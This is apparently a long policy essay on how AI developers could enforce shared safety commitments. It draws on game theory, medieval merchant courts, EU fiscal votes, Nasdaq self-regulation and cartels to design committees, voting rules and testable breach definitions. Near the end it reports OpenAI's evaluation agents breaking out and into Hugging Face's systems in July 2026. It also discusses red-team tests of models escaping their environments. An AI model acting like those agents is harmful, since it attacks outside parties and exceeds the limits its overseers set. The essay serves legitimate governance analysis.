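Under a pacing agreement, the obvious way to punish a company that speeds up is for the others to speed up too. Fudenberg and Koh show that the threat of racing together later can keep firms pacing now. But carrying out the threat exposes the punishers to the danger they agreed to avoid. In Gan's model, a government that catches its rival cheating in time resumes development only if recovering its position is worth the extra cost and risk. A sanction that doesn't change anyone's development speed avoids this drawback, although it may hurt the offender less.

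Even members that could easily punish together may prefer to forgive. The offender might apologise, promise to start testing again and ask the others to end its exclusion from a joint security project. Because the exclusion hurts all six companies, they would all gain from ending it. If the offender expected this from the start, the threat of exclusion did not deter it. In the first condition, p is then almost as high as c, so even a small g makes the breach worthwhile.

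The economists Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin analysed this problem in 1989. Their test is whether an arrangement ever reaches a point at which all the parties would rather switch to another part of the same arrangement, such as by going back to cooperation as if nothing had happened. If it does, the threat of punishment is not believable, because the parties will renegotiate. Punishment that hurts everybody fails the test. A punishment can pass if at least one punisher does no worse during it than after a pardon, because that punisher has no reason to agree to a pardon. A fine divided among the loyal members could meet this requirement, but it would also give the judges a reason to convict.

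A pardon can preserve the deterrent if it comes late enough. With a δ of 0.97 and a one-quarter detection lag, an exclusion that lowers the offender's payoff by 10 a quarter has to last at least three quarters. With a one-year lag, it has to last at least ten quarters. With the 20% chance of an ending, it has to last at least four quarters if the lag is one quarter, and no length is enough if the lag is a year. Members could fix a minimum length in advance, but they'd also need a rule that stops them from waiving it, such as requiring every loyal member to consent to a waiver.

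### How a shared record gets traders to punish

*The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) examines how merchants could have enforced contracts in medieval Europe, where a cheat could leave town. In the paper's model, two honest traders earn 1 each. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns more than 1, and the partner makes a loss. If both cheat, neither earns anything.

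When traders know each other's history, they can stay honest even if the same two never meet again. The next merchant to deal with a cheat punishes him on the victim's behalf, because the community also punishes anyone who fails to do so. But if strangers know nothing about each other's past, nobody has a reason to be honest. Long-distance traders were closer to this second situation, and collecting everyone's full history would have been expensive.

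The solution in the model is a private judge who keeps a record of unpaid judgments. Before trading, each partner can pay the judge to find out whether the other has any. A trader who is cheated can pay to bring a complaint, but only if he consulted the judge before the trade. The judge decides who cheated and awards damages. He cannot collect them, but if the cheat doesn't pay, the unpaid judgment goes on the record, and traders refuse to deal honestly with anyone who has one.

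This gives each trader a selfish reason to do what the community needs. He consults the record because he would otherwise lose the right to complain, and others would then cheat him. He boycotts a known cheat because the cheat would have no reason to be honest with him. The cheat pays the damages because his future trade is worth more to him than the damages.

For the system to hold, paying the damages has to cost the cheat at least as much as he gained by cheating, but less than his future in the market is worth. The damages also have to cover the victim's cost of complaining, or no one would report cheating. Milgrom and colleagues show that these requirements can be met under a wide range of conditions. In one of their examples, cheating earns seven times as much as honest trade, consulting the judge costs a third of an honest trader's profit, and half of any payment is lost in the transfer.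 The system still works if the discount factor from one trade to the next is at least 0.9.

The link between duties and benefits is the useful feature for AI developers. A committee could keep a list of unpaid fines and uncorrected breaches, and let only members that respect the list bring complaints. A company that kept sharing security information with a listed offender would lose the right to bring complaints. Members would then face a private penalty for staying out of a sanction, so a member might join in even when its participation is unlikely to be decisive.

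However, one part of the model transfers poorly. A merchant who receives bad cloth can see that he was cheated, but a company whose rival has skipped two months of tests sees only a new product on the market. Six developers would have little trouble remembering which of them had been convicted, but they would find it hard to learn the facts needed to convict one. A record of convictions doesn't help with that unless someone can look inside the companies.

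The history is disputed as well. *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2012) finds that public institutions enforced contracts at the fairs in north-eastern France that inspired the model, and that the fairs rose and declined with public authorities' policies. Truth on the Market's *'The Law Merchant,' by Milgrom, North, & Weingast* notes that some researchers doubt whether the merchants' law existed as a code. The mathematics doesn't depend on the history, so the model still shows that a judge without force could work in principle, but it is poor evidence that one ever did.

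### Why punishers need an agreed line

A member's chance of being decisive depends on what it expects the others to do, and they may not agree that anything wrong has happened. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) treats a government's respect for its citizens' rights as a coordination problem of this kind. Citizens can police their rulers only if they act together, but their different interests and circumstances make it hard to coordinate without help. A constitution limits a government when officials obey it out of self-interest, because they expect citizens to turn against them if they don't. *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* (Weingast, 2005) begins with the smallest version of the problem, one sovereign and two citizens.

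Hadfield and Weingast analyze a commercial case with two buyers and a seller. The seller can ignore a temporary boycott by one buyer, but it is better off honoring its contracts if both buyers would boycott it. Each buyer has a private opinion about what counts as a breach of contract, and neither can see the other's. A buyer who boycotts alone takes a loss and achieves nothing. The buyers therefore need a public body that classifies conduct as a breach or not, and each must know that the other relies on it.

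That body has to agree with each buyer often enough that both prefer having its rulings enforced to having no enforcement. If the rulings never cover what one buyer cares about, that buyer will stop boycotting, and the threat of a boycott will no longer deter the seller. The same applies to every committee member whose participation is necessary for the sanction. If five developers need a cloud provider to cut off an offender's computing, their definition of a breach has to cover something the provider wants to prevent.

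Hadfield and Weingast conclude that the rulings should be public, clear, stable and impartial, and that parties should be able to present evidence and arguments when a new kind of case comes up. Lawyers often recommend these qualities for the sake of fairness, but here they are needed so that each punisher can predict what the others will do. Even Wang's two scorers often disagreed about the loosely worded promises to Biden's White House, and rival companies could not count on one another to enforce such wording. They could coordinate on enforcing a specific promise such as "two months of testing before release", but not a vague one such as "robust internal controls".

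### What two models of AI development add

Several researchers have built these incentives into models of AI development. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers competing for a prize far larger than their income along the way. In each round, a developer can pay for safety precautions or ignore them and move faster. A developer that ignores them risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned.

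The right outcome depends on how likely a disaster is. If ignoring precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, Han and colleagues' formulas give three ranges. Above a disaster probability of about 78%, developers choose safety without enforcement. Below 33%, both developers are better off taking the risk. Between those two figures, both would be better off being safe, but they end up taking risks anyway.

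Before the race, the two can agree to be safe, and the agreement stands only if both accept. A developer that accepts and then cheats may face punishment from its partner, which slows the cheat down but also slows the punisher. The simulated population contains five kinds of developer:

- One makes the agreement, keeps it, and punishes cheats.
- One makes and keeps the agreement but leaves the punishing to others, which makes it a second-order free-rider.
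- One makes the agreement and cheats.
- One refuses to sign and openly takes risks.
- One refuses to sign but is safe anyway.

Over time, developers copy whichever strategy earns more. When the risk of disaster is low, those that openly take risks dominate. Punishers dominate in the lower part of the middle zone, where enforcement matters most. When the risk is high, developers that are safe without signing take over. Punishers do well in the middle zone partly because they commit to safety only if their rival signs too. If it refuses, they take risks themselves, so refusing brings no advantage. Cheats can survive if punishing slows the punisher as much as it slows the offender. The results are similar when an outside institution does the punishing.

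In this model, sanctions do harm when they apply to all developers, including those that never promised anything. If the risk is low and punishment is effective and takes few resources, these sanctions suppress risk-taking that would have left the developers better off. A regulator could avoid this by punishing only where the risk is high, but it may not know how high the risk is early in a technology's life. A voluntary agreement avoids the problem because a developer that thinks the precautions are pointless can decline to sign.

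I would treat that last result with caution. In Han and colleagues' model, a disaster destroys the earnings of the developer that took the risk and harms nobody else, so taking the risk can count as the better choice even when the probability of disaster is as high as a third. If an AI model might help someone make a biological weapon, most of the loss would fall on people outside the race, and the range of conditions where risk-taking is acceptable would shrink or vanish. Their finding about cheats is safer to carry over, since it depends only on what the competitors can gain from one another.

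A weak standard can also reduce safety. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a company that creates a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The two share the revenue, and each can pay to make the product safer.

The simplest formulas can be worked by hand. Suppose each unit of safety brings in revenue of 4, which the creator and the specialist split evenly, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 1 unit, so the product reaches a safety level of 2 and each company earns 3. If a regulator requires the specialist to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 1.8, the creator can stop spending on safety because the specialist has to supply all 1.8 units itself. Safety then falls from 2 to 1.8, the creator's profit rises to 3.6, and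 the specialist's drops to 0.36.

The result reverses if the regulator sets suitable standards for both companies. If the creator has to reach 1.2 and the specialist 2.4, safety rises to 2.4 and each earns 3.36, more than without regulation. Each company wanted the other to invest more, and the standards let them both commit to it.

Han and colleagues model a voluntary agreement that binds both competitors in the same way. The harmful rule in Laufer and colleagues' model sets a low standard and binds only one of two companies, each of which can replace the other's safety work with its own. Direct competitors are not in that position, so the second model doesn't show that a weak promise among frontier developers would backfire. That danger would arise if the developers set standards only for the businesses that build products on their models. Members might well be tempted to do this, since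 it would require little of them and would look like action.

### What a designer has to estimate

These quantities are hard to measure, but a range is often enough to show whether a promise could hold. The designer needs separate figures for each member, because one company may gain from cheating even if the average member would not.

- The gain from a breach, g: the revenue from releasing early plus the staff time and computing saved. It will be highest for a company that is just behind a rival or about to raise money.
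- The detection lag, k, from the first day of the breach to the day the sanction takes effect. Hearings and appeals count towards it.
- The loss from punishment, c − p, after allowing for what the offender can buy or build instead, and for how long the exclusion will last before the others relent.
- The discount factor, δ, of the people who will decide whether to cheat, who may be more impatient than the company's owners.
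- The chance each quarter that the contest ends, how much a breach would raise it, and what the company thinks winning is worth. If members privately give very different answers, the designer should plan for the most extreme one.
- The likelihood of a disaster that would hurt all the members, as they themselves judge it, and how much of the damage would fall on outsiders.
- The cost to each member of taking part in a sanction, s, and what the agreement is worth to it, V. A supplier that sells to the offender needs its own calculation.
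- The chance that each member's participation is decisive, π, which depends on how many have to take part and how reliable the others are.
- How often members would agree that a breach has occurred. The designer can test this before anyone signs by giving each company the same ten invented cases and comparing the verdicts.

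## Choosing who sits on the committee and who votes

Even if enough members are willing to punish a breach, the voting rules can stop them. The designer has to decide whether every party sits on the committee, whether outsiders join them, whether the accused votes, how large a majority a penalty needs, and what happens when the vote falls short. Governments in the European Union (EU) and American securities dealers have both judged their peers under such rules, with mixed results.

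### What speaks for each choice

If every party sits on the committee, none can complain about being excluded, and each company that has to carry out a sanction has had a say in it. A small panel can meet sooner and exposes fewer trade secrets. Panels work best in an industry with hundreds of firms, where the organiser can find judges who have no dealings with the accused. With three to six frontier developers, there may be no such judges.

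Independent members neither work for a party nor depend on one for income, so they gain little from a conviction or an acquittal. But they know less about the work than a rival's engineers do, and somebody has to appoint them.

Few people would let an accused company vote on its own guilt, although a company may refuse to sign an agreement that denies it that vote. Deciding who else should stand down is harder. Magna Carta's clause 55 excluded members with a similar claim of their own, and a modern rule could also exclude the accused's shareholders, suppliers and large customers.

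A simple majority rule makes every penalty easier to impose, including a mistaken one. Requiring unanimity protects the accused from a hostile committee and guarantees that everyone who must carry out the penalty supports it, but it also lets any voting member block a penalty.

In most bodies, a penalty applies only if enough members vote for it, which protects the innocent. A reversed rule applies the proposed penalty unless a majority votes to reject it. This helps when members don't want to be seen accusing a peer, because abstaining or staying away no longer helps the accused. The reversed rule is safe only if someone other than the judges proposes the penalty, since otherwise an accusation alone would be enough to convict.

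### France and Germany, November 2003

Countries that use the euro agreed to keep their budget deficits below 3% of gross domestic product, because overspending by one government can harm the others. The European Commission, the EU's executive, investigates and makes recommendations, and the Council, made up of the member governments' finance ministers, decides. The Council first finds that a deficit is excessive and sets a deadline for correcting it. If the government does too little, the Council can say so, then give formal notice, and finally impose sanctions.

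By June 2003 the Council had found excessive deficits in Germany and France. That autumn the Commission recommended giving both formal notice, the last step before sanctions. When the ministers voted on 25 November, each accused government did not vote on its own case but did vote on the other's, as the European Court of Justice's *Commission v Council* (2004) records.

Larger countries had more votes. In France's case, the other eleven euro countries held 60 votes and formal notice needed 40, according to *Voorbereiding eurogroep*, a Commission press briefing (Thomas and Todd, 2003). The six countries in favour, listed in *The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact* (Dutzler and Hable, 2005), held 30 votes between them. Germany's 10 votes would have covered the shortfall. Germany's case failed by the same margin, which France's 10 votes would also have covered.

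Barring both accused governments from both cases would not have changed the Council's decision. Notice would have needed 34 of the remaining 50 votes, and only 30 were in favour. Italy, with 10 votes, had also refused. A US diplomatic cable, published in Scoop's *The EU Stability and Growth Pact*, attributes this to self-interest, because Italy's own deficit was likely to be close to the limit the following year. Dutzler and Hable blame the "mutual backing" of present and prospective offenders. If a rule excludes only members with open cases, members that expect to be accused next can still vote.

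The ministers then adopted softer conclusions, which gave both countries until 2005 to comply without putting them on formal notice. The Commission had also proposed 2005, so it and the ministers disagreed mainly about the threat of sanctions. The softer text on France passed with exactly the 40 votes it needed. Belgium and Greece voted for it, although they had also voted for formal notice. Belgium's finance minister, Didier Reynders, admitted in the Mail & Guardian that it would be hard to promise respect for a new EU treaty while "seeking blocking minorities to avoid applying the current one".

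The Commission sued, and in July 2004 the court annulled the conclusions because the ministers had made further action depend on what France and Germany had promised, and had changed the deadline without a new recommendation from the Commission. However, the court held that a vote that falls short of the required majority is not a decision, so it could not annul the failed vote. It did not say whether the Council could ever be required to act. The economist Daniel Gros told VOA that the Council still had "the last word" on fines.

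A right of appeal therefore may not correct a wrongful acquittal, though it protects a member from a wrongful conviction. Requiring the judges to explain their decisions is a partial remedy. In 1997, a resolution by EU leaders invited the Council to give written reasons whenever it did not follow a recommendation, and to publish how each country voted. According to the cable, the Commission complained in 2003 that the ministers had given no explanation.

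### Making the penalty the default

In 2011 the EU reversed its voting rule for fines. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1173/2011* (2011), the Commission recommends a fine of 0.2% of GDP, which stands unless a qualified majority of the Council (a large weighted majority) rejects it within ten days.

The 2003 votes show how much this could matter. Suppose the Commission had recommended fining France, and rejecting the fine had required 40 of the 60 votes. The five governments that refused to give formal notice held only 30, so the fine would have stood. If Belgium and Greece had joined them, as they did for the softer text, they would have had exactly 40. The outcome would have depended on those two governments, which disliked letting France off and would have had to vote openly to do so.

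The regulation has two weak points. Before the Commission can recommend a fine, the Council has to find that the government took no effective action, and that vote follows the ordinary rule, not the reversed one. The Commission can also recommend reducing or cancelling the fine. In 2016 the Council found that Spain and Portugal had taken no effective action, but the Commission recommended fines of zero and the Council accepted this. A reversed rule makes any proposal harder to reject, including a lenient one, so choosing who proposes penalties matters as much as choosing who votes on them.

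In the regulation's first ten years, the Council did not fine any government for running an excessive deficit, but it fined Spain about €19 million in 2015 and Austria about €27 million in 2018 because regional authorities had misreported their finances. It imposed those fines under a separate article, which lets the Commission inspect government accounts on site and has the Council vote by its ordinary rule. Two small fines are weak evidence, but they suggest that members are more willing to punish a peer when the question is narrow and an investigator has already established the facts.

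### How two accused governments could shield each other

Article 7 of the EU treaty deals with governments that violate the EU's basic values, such as the independence of courts. A formal warning needs the votes of 21 governments. Before the Council can suspend a country's voting rights, every government except the accused must agree that a serious and persistent breach exists.

Unanimity is hard to reach even when the accused has no allies. If each of the other 26 governments were 95% likely to agree, independently of the rest, all of them would agree only about a quarter of the time. If one of them were a committed ally of the accused, they would never all agree.

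Poland and Hungary each had such an ally. The Commission began the procedure against Poland in 2017, and the European Parliament began it against Hungary in 2018 (Genovese 2026, *MEPs on track to end article 7 'nuclear option' against Hungary*). The treaty excludes only the government whose case is being decided, so Poland and Hungary could vote on each other's cases. Each said that it would block sanctions against the other. Hearing the two cases together, with neither government voting in either, would have prevented this, but any third government could still have blocked the sanctions.

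The unanimity requirement is not the only obstacle, since Hungary's case never got past the stage that needs only 21 votes. By May 2025 the Council had discussed the country eight times without moving to the next stage, according to Euronews (2025). That month 20 governments signed a declaration against Hungary's new anti-LGBT+ measures within a day of its launch. European Pravda's *Will Hungary lose its EU veto power and which countries oppose it* (2025) still found too few votes for a warning, partly because some governments feared setting a precedent that others might later use against them, a risk that signing a declaration does not carry.

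Neither case reached sanctions. Poland's ended in 2024 after a change of government. By September 2026, after Hungarian voters had replaced Viktor Orbán, the European Parliament was preparing to end Hungary's case too. That vote needs a two-thirds majority. Genovese reports that the Parliament's largest group is ready to push for withdrawing the case, partly to give a victory to Hungary's new governing party, a member of the group. An accused party's allies can therefore affect when a case ends as well as whether it succeeds, so a committee should also apply its exclusions to votes on pardons.

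### How dealers controlled discipline on Nasdaq

The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) was a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run body that makes and enforces rules for its members. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervised it. The NASD also owned the Nasdaq stock market, where dealers called market makers quoted one price to buy a share and a higher price to sell it, and earned the difference.

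In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz published a study of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares. Dealers could quote prices in eighths of a dollar, but for 70 of the 100 they almost never used the odd eighths, such as $10⅛ or $10⅜. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more. Competing dealers would normally undercut one another, so the pattern suggested that they were cooperating at their customers' expense.

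The SEC investigated for 19 months and filed disciplinary charges in August 1996. The NASD settled without admitting or denying wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Comes Down Hard on Parent of Nasdaq*. According to the SEC's report, the NASD was aware of the pricing convention as early as 1990. In a passage that the securities-law site RRBDLAW quotes, the SEC criticises the NASD for not pursuing "clear indications of possible violations" and says market makers' influence made the consequences worse.

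The report's section on the dealers' influence over discipline begins with the NASD's emphasis on policing the Small Order Execution System, which filled small orders automatically. Some day traders used the system to profit from dealers that were slow to update their prices. The NASD pursued these traders, who cost the dealers money, while overlooking practices that made the dealers money. A committee of AI developers could likewise enforce its rules more strictly against a small competitor that undercuts the rest.

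In the settlement the SEC (1996) announced, the NASD agreed to put more public representatives on its boards, insulate its staff from members' commercial interests and have professional officers run disciplinary hearings. It also moved regulation into a separate subsidiary. In 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

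FINRA's by-laws require public governors, who have no material business relationship with a securities firm, to outnumber industry governors on its board. The firms elect seven of the industry governors: three from small firms, one from a medium-sized firm and three from large ones. The board appoints the public governors. A panel of one professional hearing officer and two people from the industry usually decides individual cases. Peers can outvote the hearing officer on a verdict, but they are a minority on the board that oversees the system, and the SEC can overturn the result.

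This division of labour would suit AI developers because it uses their expertise to judge cases without letting them control what the committee investigates. But the NASD adopted its reforms under pressure from an agency above it that could bring charges, and a committee founded on a voluntary accord would have no such agency above it.

### Counting votes in a committee of five

Suppose five developers form a committee and one of them is accused. One of the other four is an ally that always sides with it. If the accused is guilty, each of the remaining three has an 80% chance of supporting a penalty. If it is innocent, each still has a 30% chance of doing so, because a conviction would hurt a competitor. These probabilities are invented, and the calculation assumes the three vote independently.

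| Rule | Support needed from the other three | Chance of penalty if guilty | Chance of penalty if innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority, accused votes | All three | 51% | 3% |
| Simple majority, accused excluded | All three | 51% | 3% |
| Simple majority, accused and ally excluded | Two | 90% | 22% |
| Unanimity without the accused | Cannot pass | 0% | 0% |
| Reversed rule, accused excluded | Two must decline to reject | 90% | 22% |

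Under simple majority, excluding the accused from a committee of five makes no difference, because a penalty needs three votes whether five members vote or four. In a committee of six it would help, because the number of votes needed would fall from four to three. If there were only three developers, excluding the accused would leave its ally and one other member, and the ally could block any penalty.

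Under the reversed rule, excluding the accused from the vote is essential because the ally then needs two of the other three members to help it reject the penalty. If the accused could vote, the ally would need only one of them.

Excluding the ally and reversing the rule both raise the chance of punishing a guilty member to 90%, but they also make punishing an innocent one about eight times as likely. This risk to innocent members is the main argument against a reversed rule among direct competitors. A trustworthy investigator would reduce it by dropping weak cases before they reach a vote. The 22% applies only to innocent companies for which someone has recommended a penalty.

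### Too many ties to exclude everyone

The table assumes one ally, but frontier developers have ties to several of their peers. Suppose Anthropic is the accused among the six companies in the White House Accord. Google has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sells it computing power. Nvidia has agreed to invest in Anthropic and makes chips that it uses. Both therefore have a reason to acquit. If they recuse themselves, the remaining judges are Meta, OpenAI and xAI, which all compete with Anthropic and so have a reason to convict.

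If OpenAI were the accused, Nvidia would again have a conflict of interest. So would Google, which rents computing power to OpenAI, and xAI, because Elon Musk, who controls it, has sued OpenAI. That would leave only Anthropic and Meta to judge the case. A strict rule on conflicts might leave nobody to hear some cases, while a loose one would let a company's largest investor judge that company.

The members could agree on limits in advance. For example, a company would have to stand down if it owns more than 5% of the accused or receives more than 5% of its revenue from the accused. The limits would need to apply in both directions, because a developer that depends on the accused for computing power may be afraid to vote against it. Even well-chosen limits would not address fear of precedent, which influenced the 2003 outcome more than any financial tie did.

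### Independent majorities and who appoints them

A bench with a majority of independent members avoids much of this problem. Suppose it has three independents and two developers, and one of the developers is an ally of the accused. A penalty then needs three of the other four votes. If each of those four members is 80% likely to recognise a real breach, a guilty company is penalised 82% of the time. If each independent is only 10% likely to convict an innocent company, and the rival developer is still 30% likely to, an innocent company is penalised about 1% of the time. Both figures are better than those for simple majority in the table.

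Independent members may be worse than a rival developer at recognising a breach. If each were only 60% likely to recognise one, the committee would penalise a guilty company 56% of the time, still slightly more often than the 51% for a committee of developers. The two developers on the committee can also explain the technical evidence to the other members, provided that the accused company can hear and answer their explanation.

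These benefits depend on how the independents get and keep their seats. If the developers appoint them for short, renewable terms, an independent who wants to stay has a reason to avoid offending the largest companies. If the board chooses its own public members, as FINRA's does, a bad board can keep choosing bad members. If the government appoints them all, the committee becomes more like a regulator, and a government that wants a model released quickly can appoint people likely to approve it.

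Combining outside nomination, vetoes and a lottery would make it harder for anyone to choose a judge for a particular case. An outside body, such as an arbitration institute, could list fifteen qualified people who own no shares in any developer. Each of six developers could strike one name, leaving at least nine, and a lottery could pick three of them whenever a case arose. They should serve one long, non-renewable term, paid from a fund that the members filled in advance, and agree not to work for any member for some years afterwards. Few experts may meet these conditions, since many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them or hope to.

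The committee also needs a default rule for filling vacancies. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, could fill a vacancy only if every member government agreed. The United States blocked new appointments, and in December 2019 the body no longer had the three judges it needed to hear a case. An AI developer that expected to lose a case could stop the committee from hearing it in the same way, by refusing to approve any candidate. If the members don't agree on a replacement within, say, thirty days, the outside body should appoint one.

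## Defining a breach and finding out about it

A committee free of conflicts of interest still needs a definite question to decide. When EU finance ministers judged France and Germany in 2003, they had an agreed deficit limit of 3% of GDP and official accounts to compare with it. A committee of AI developers has no such standard or evidence until its members write down what counts as a breach and give someone the means to find out what a company did internally.

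### Turning a promise into a rule

The signatories of the White House Accord promised "robust internal controls" that, among other things, stop their models from hacking into systems. If a model got out of a test and into another firm's network, a judge could call the controls robust because they had stopped a thousand earlier attempts, or weak because they failed once, without misreading the text.

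A testable rule specifies who must act, what they must do, how much is enough, when they must do it by, and what evidence will show that they did it. The numbers below are invented.

| Part | What the accord leaves open | A testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who in the company is responsible | The head of security, who signs the result on the company's behalf |
| Act | What "robust" controls consist of | Hiring an outside team to try to make the model break out of its test environment |
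| Threshold | How often the controls may fail | At least 200 attempts, none of which reaches an outside system |
| Date | When the controls have to work | At least seven days before anyone lets the model run code inside the company |
| Evidence | What the other signatories get to see | Complete logs, which the company sends to the committee's fact-finder the same day and keeps for two years |

A company can obey this rule and still have an accident. If none of 200 independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate is below about 1.5% with 95% confidence, which offers little reassurance when a company runs thousands of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). A company can also evade the rule by hiring a weak team or describing a new model as a version of an old one. A general clause against evasion would make the rule vague again. A reasonable compromise is to punish only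 violations of the specific rule, and to treat the general promise as grounds for opening an inquiry or tightening the rule.

One of Anthropic's own rules comes close to this form. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), when a new model advances the frontier, the company waits 14 days before using it to help develop later models, except for safety work. The actor, the act and the period are clear. But someone still has to decide whether a model "advances the frontier", on which day its training ended, and whether an engineer who used it to fix a training program was doing safety work. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. A longer wait would give companies more reason to dispute those details.

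Even a numerical threshold can fail if nobody can measure the quantity precisely. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the same report, where the company's central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, used the private figures to calculate 1.97 from one indicator. It later estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

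The uncertainty led to a disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further. In a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, she said that the company's "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been passed.

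Suppose a committee required extra safeguards once the speed-up reached two. Anthropic would have had to act if it bore the burden of showing that the whole interval lay below two, but not if an accuser had to show that the whole interval lay above two. The rule therefore has to specify the measure, who takes it and which side bears the burden of proof. It makes sense to let doubt trigger a precaution, which causes some delay, but to demand clearer proof before imposing a penalty.

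### Keeping the investigator away from the vote

Innocent III objected that the twenty-five barons were judges in their own case. A rival that both investigates and votes would invite the same objection, and it would also see a competitor's code. A separate fact-finder can read the code and tell the judges only what they need to know, such as whether the company made its 200 attempts, when, and how many succeeded. The judges then decide whether the conduct was a breach, an accident or a fair reading of an unclear rule.

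Separating fact-finding from judging also makes it harder to distort the facts to suit a verdict. If the fact-finder publishes its findings before the vote, a judge who wants to acquit a friend has to explain why those facts don't amount to a breach. The accused company should be able to see the findings before publication and point out errors, but not edit them.

A separate fact-finder lengthens the detection lag, though, and whoever chooses what to investigate decides much of the outcome. For example, the NASD's staff pursued day traders and left the dealers alone, which favored the dealers without any judge having to rule for them. A committee could limit both problems by giving the fact-finder a deadline, letting any member start an inquiry, and putting every member through the same routine checks.

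### When bad luck looks like cheating

Sometimes a fact-finder can't tell a breach from an accident. The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter modelled this problem in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), using a cartel, a group of firms that agree to sell less so that prices stay high. Each firm knows its own sales and the market price but cannot see what the others sell. When the price drops, it can't tell whether another member secretly sold too much or customers happened to buy less.

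The firms can still cooperate if they agree on a trigger price. Whenever the price falls below it, they all go back to competing for a fixed number of periods, and then resume the agreement. If the threat is strong enough, nobody cheats, so every firm can infer that a low price came from weak demand. They still have to carry out the punishment, because cheating would become safe if they excused low prices. But the punishment also has to end, because weak demand will eventually push the price below the trigger, and an endless punishment would then destroy the agreement.

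A committee that judges companies by their accidents would face the same difficulty. Suppose it excludes any company that has three or more serious incidents in a quarter. A careful developer averages one a quarter, and a developer that skips its safety tests averages three. If incidents occur independently, the careful developer will still have three or more in about 8% of quarters, compared with 58% for the careless one.

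With the numbers used earlier (a gain of 20 a quarter from skipping the tests, a loss of 10 a quarter from exclusion, and a discount factor of 0.97), an exclusion has to last at least seven quarters to deter cheating, up from three when the committee could recognise a breach for certain. With exclusions that long, a company that never skipped a test would still spend about 36% of its time excluded. If there is also a 20% chance each quarter that the contest ends, even permanent exclusion is too weak at a loss of 10 a quarter, and the loss has to rise to about 15.

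Counting incidents over a whole year separates the two companies much better. The careful one will have eight or more incidents in about 5% of years and the careless one in about 91%. But a company that cheats could then gain from it for up to a year before the committee acts. It is better to collect direct evidence of what the company did. A log that shows whether the company ran its tests contains far less noise than a count of the incidents that followed, which is a strong reason to write rules about what companies do rather than how their models turn out.

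### Two cartels that policed themselves

Porter tested the theory on American railways in *A Study of Cartel Stability* (1983). The railways that carried grain and other freight from Chicago to the Atlantic coast formed the Joint Executive Committee in 1879. The committee allotted each railway a share of the traffic and collected weekly accounts so that members could see how much each had carried. But a railway could secretly offer a shipper a discount, and its share could also change by chance.

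The data covered 328 weeks between 1880 and 1886 and included grain rates, tonnage and whether the Great Lakes were open to competing ships. Porter could not observe secret discounts, so he estimated demand and pricing together and used the pattern of prices and quantities to sort the weeks into periods of cooperation and price war. Other things equal, rates were about 66% higher in cooperative weeks and tonnage about 33% lower. Price wars broke out several times, and the railways returned to cooperation after each one.

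This fits a system of temporary punishments. It is weaker evidence that the railways were punishing innocent members, because weekly totals don't show why a price war began, and new railways entering the market may have disrupted the agreed shares. A price war was also a clumsy punishment because it hurt every member, including those that had kept to the agreement.

David Genesove and Wallace Mullin had more direct evidence on a later cartel, the Sugar Institute. *Rules, Communication, and Collusion* (2001) draws on detailed notes of its weekly meetings. The Institute was an association of American cane-sugar refiners that began at the end of 1927 and lost a Supreme Court case in 1936. The refiners agreed to announce their prices openly and give no secret concessions, but they did not fix prices or output. They also standardised their terms of sale so that a hidden discount would be easier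 to spot.

The notes show that members used the meetings to interpret the rules, adapt them to new situations and explain conduct that others might mistake for cheating. Before retaliating for an alleged violation, members tried to establish whether it had happened. Some members did cheat, but the response was limited and often only matched the offender's concession. Genesove and Mullin attribute this restraint partly to the refiners' contracts with their selling agents.

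The firms in Green and Porter's model can't talk to each other, so they punish whenever the price is low. The refiners could ask questions before punishing, which spared them many pointless price wars. Their leniency may also have encouraged some cheating, but the institute still raised prices, so severe punishment was not essential there.

AI developers could also standardise their test formats, log formats and definition of an incident. Breaches would be harder for them to detect, because a refiner could also hear about a rival's discount from a customer, and AI developers have no such source.

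### How long the 2026 incidents took to surface

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, five days after it began, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Featured Research* page dates the resulting report to 26 August, 46 days after the attack began.

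That is about half a quarter, which would be fast enough for most of the penalties considered earlier. But the case surfaced quickly because a victim noticed and spoke out. The independent investigation was also limited. The researchers had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

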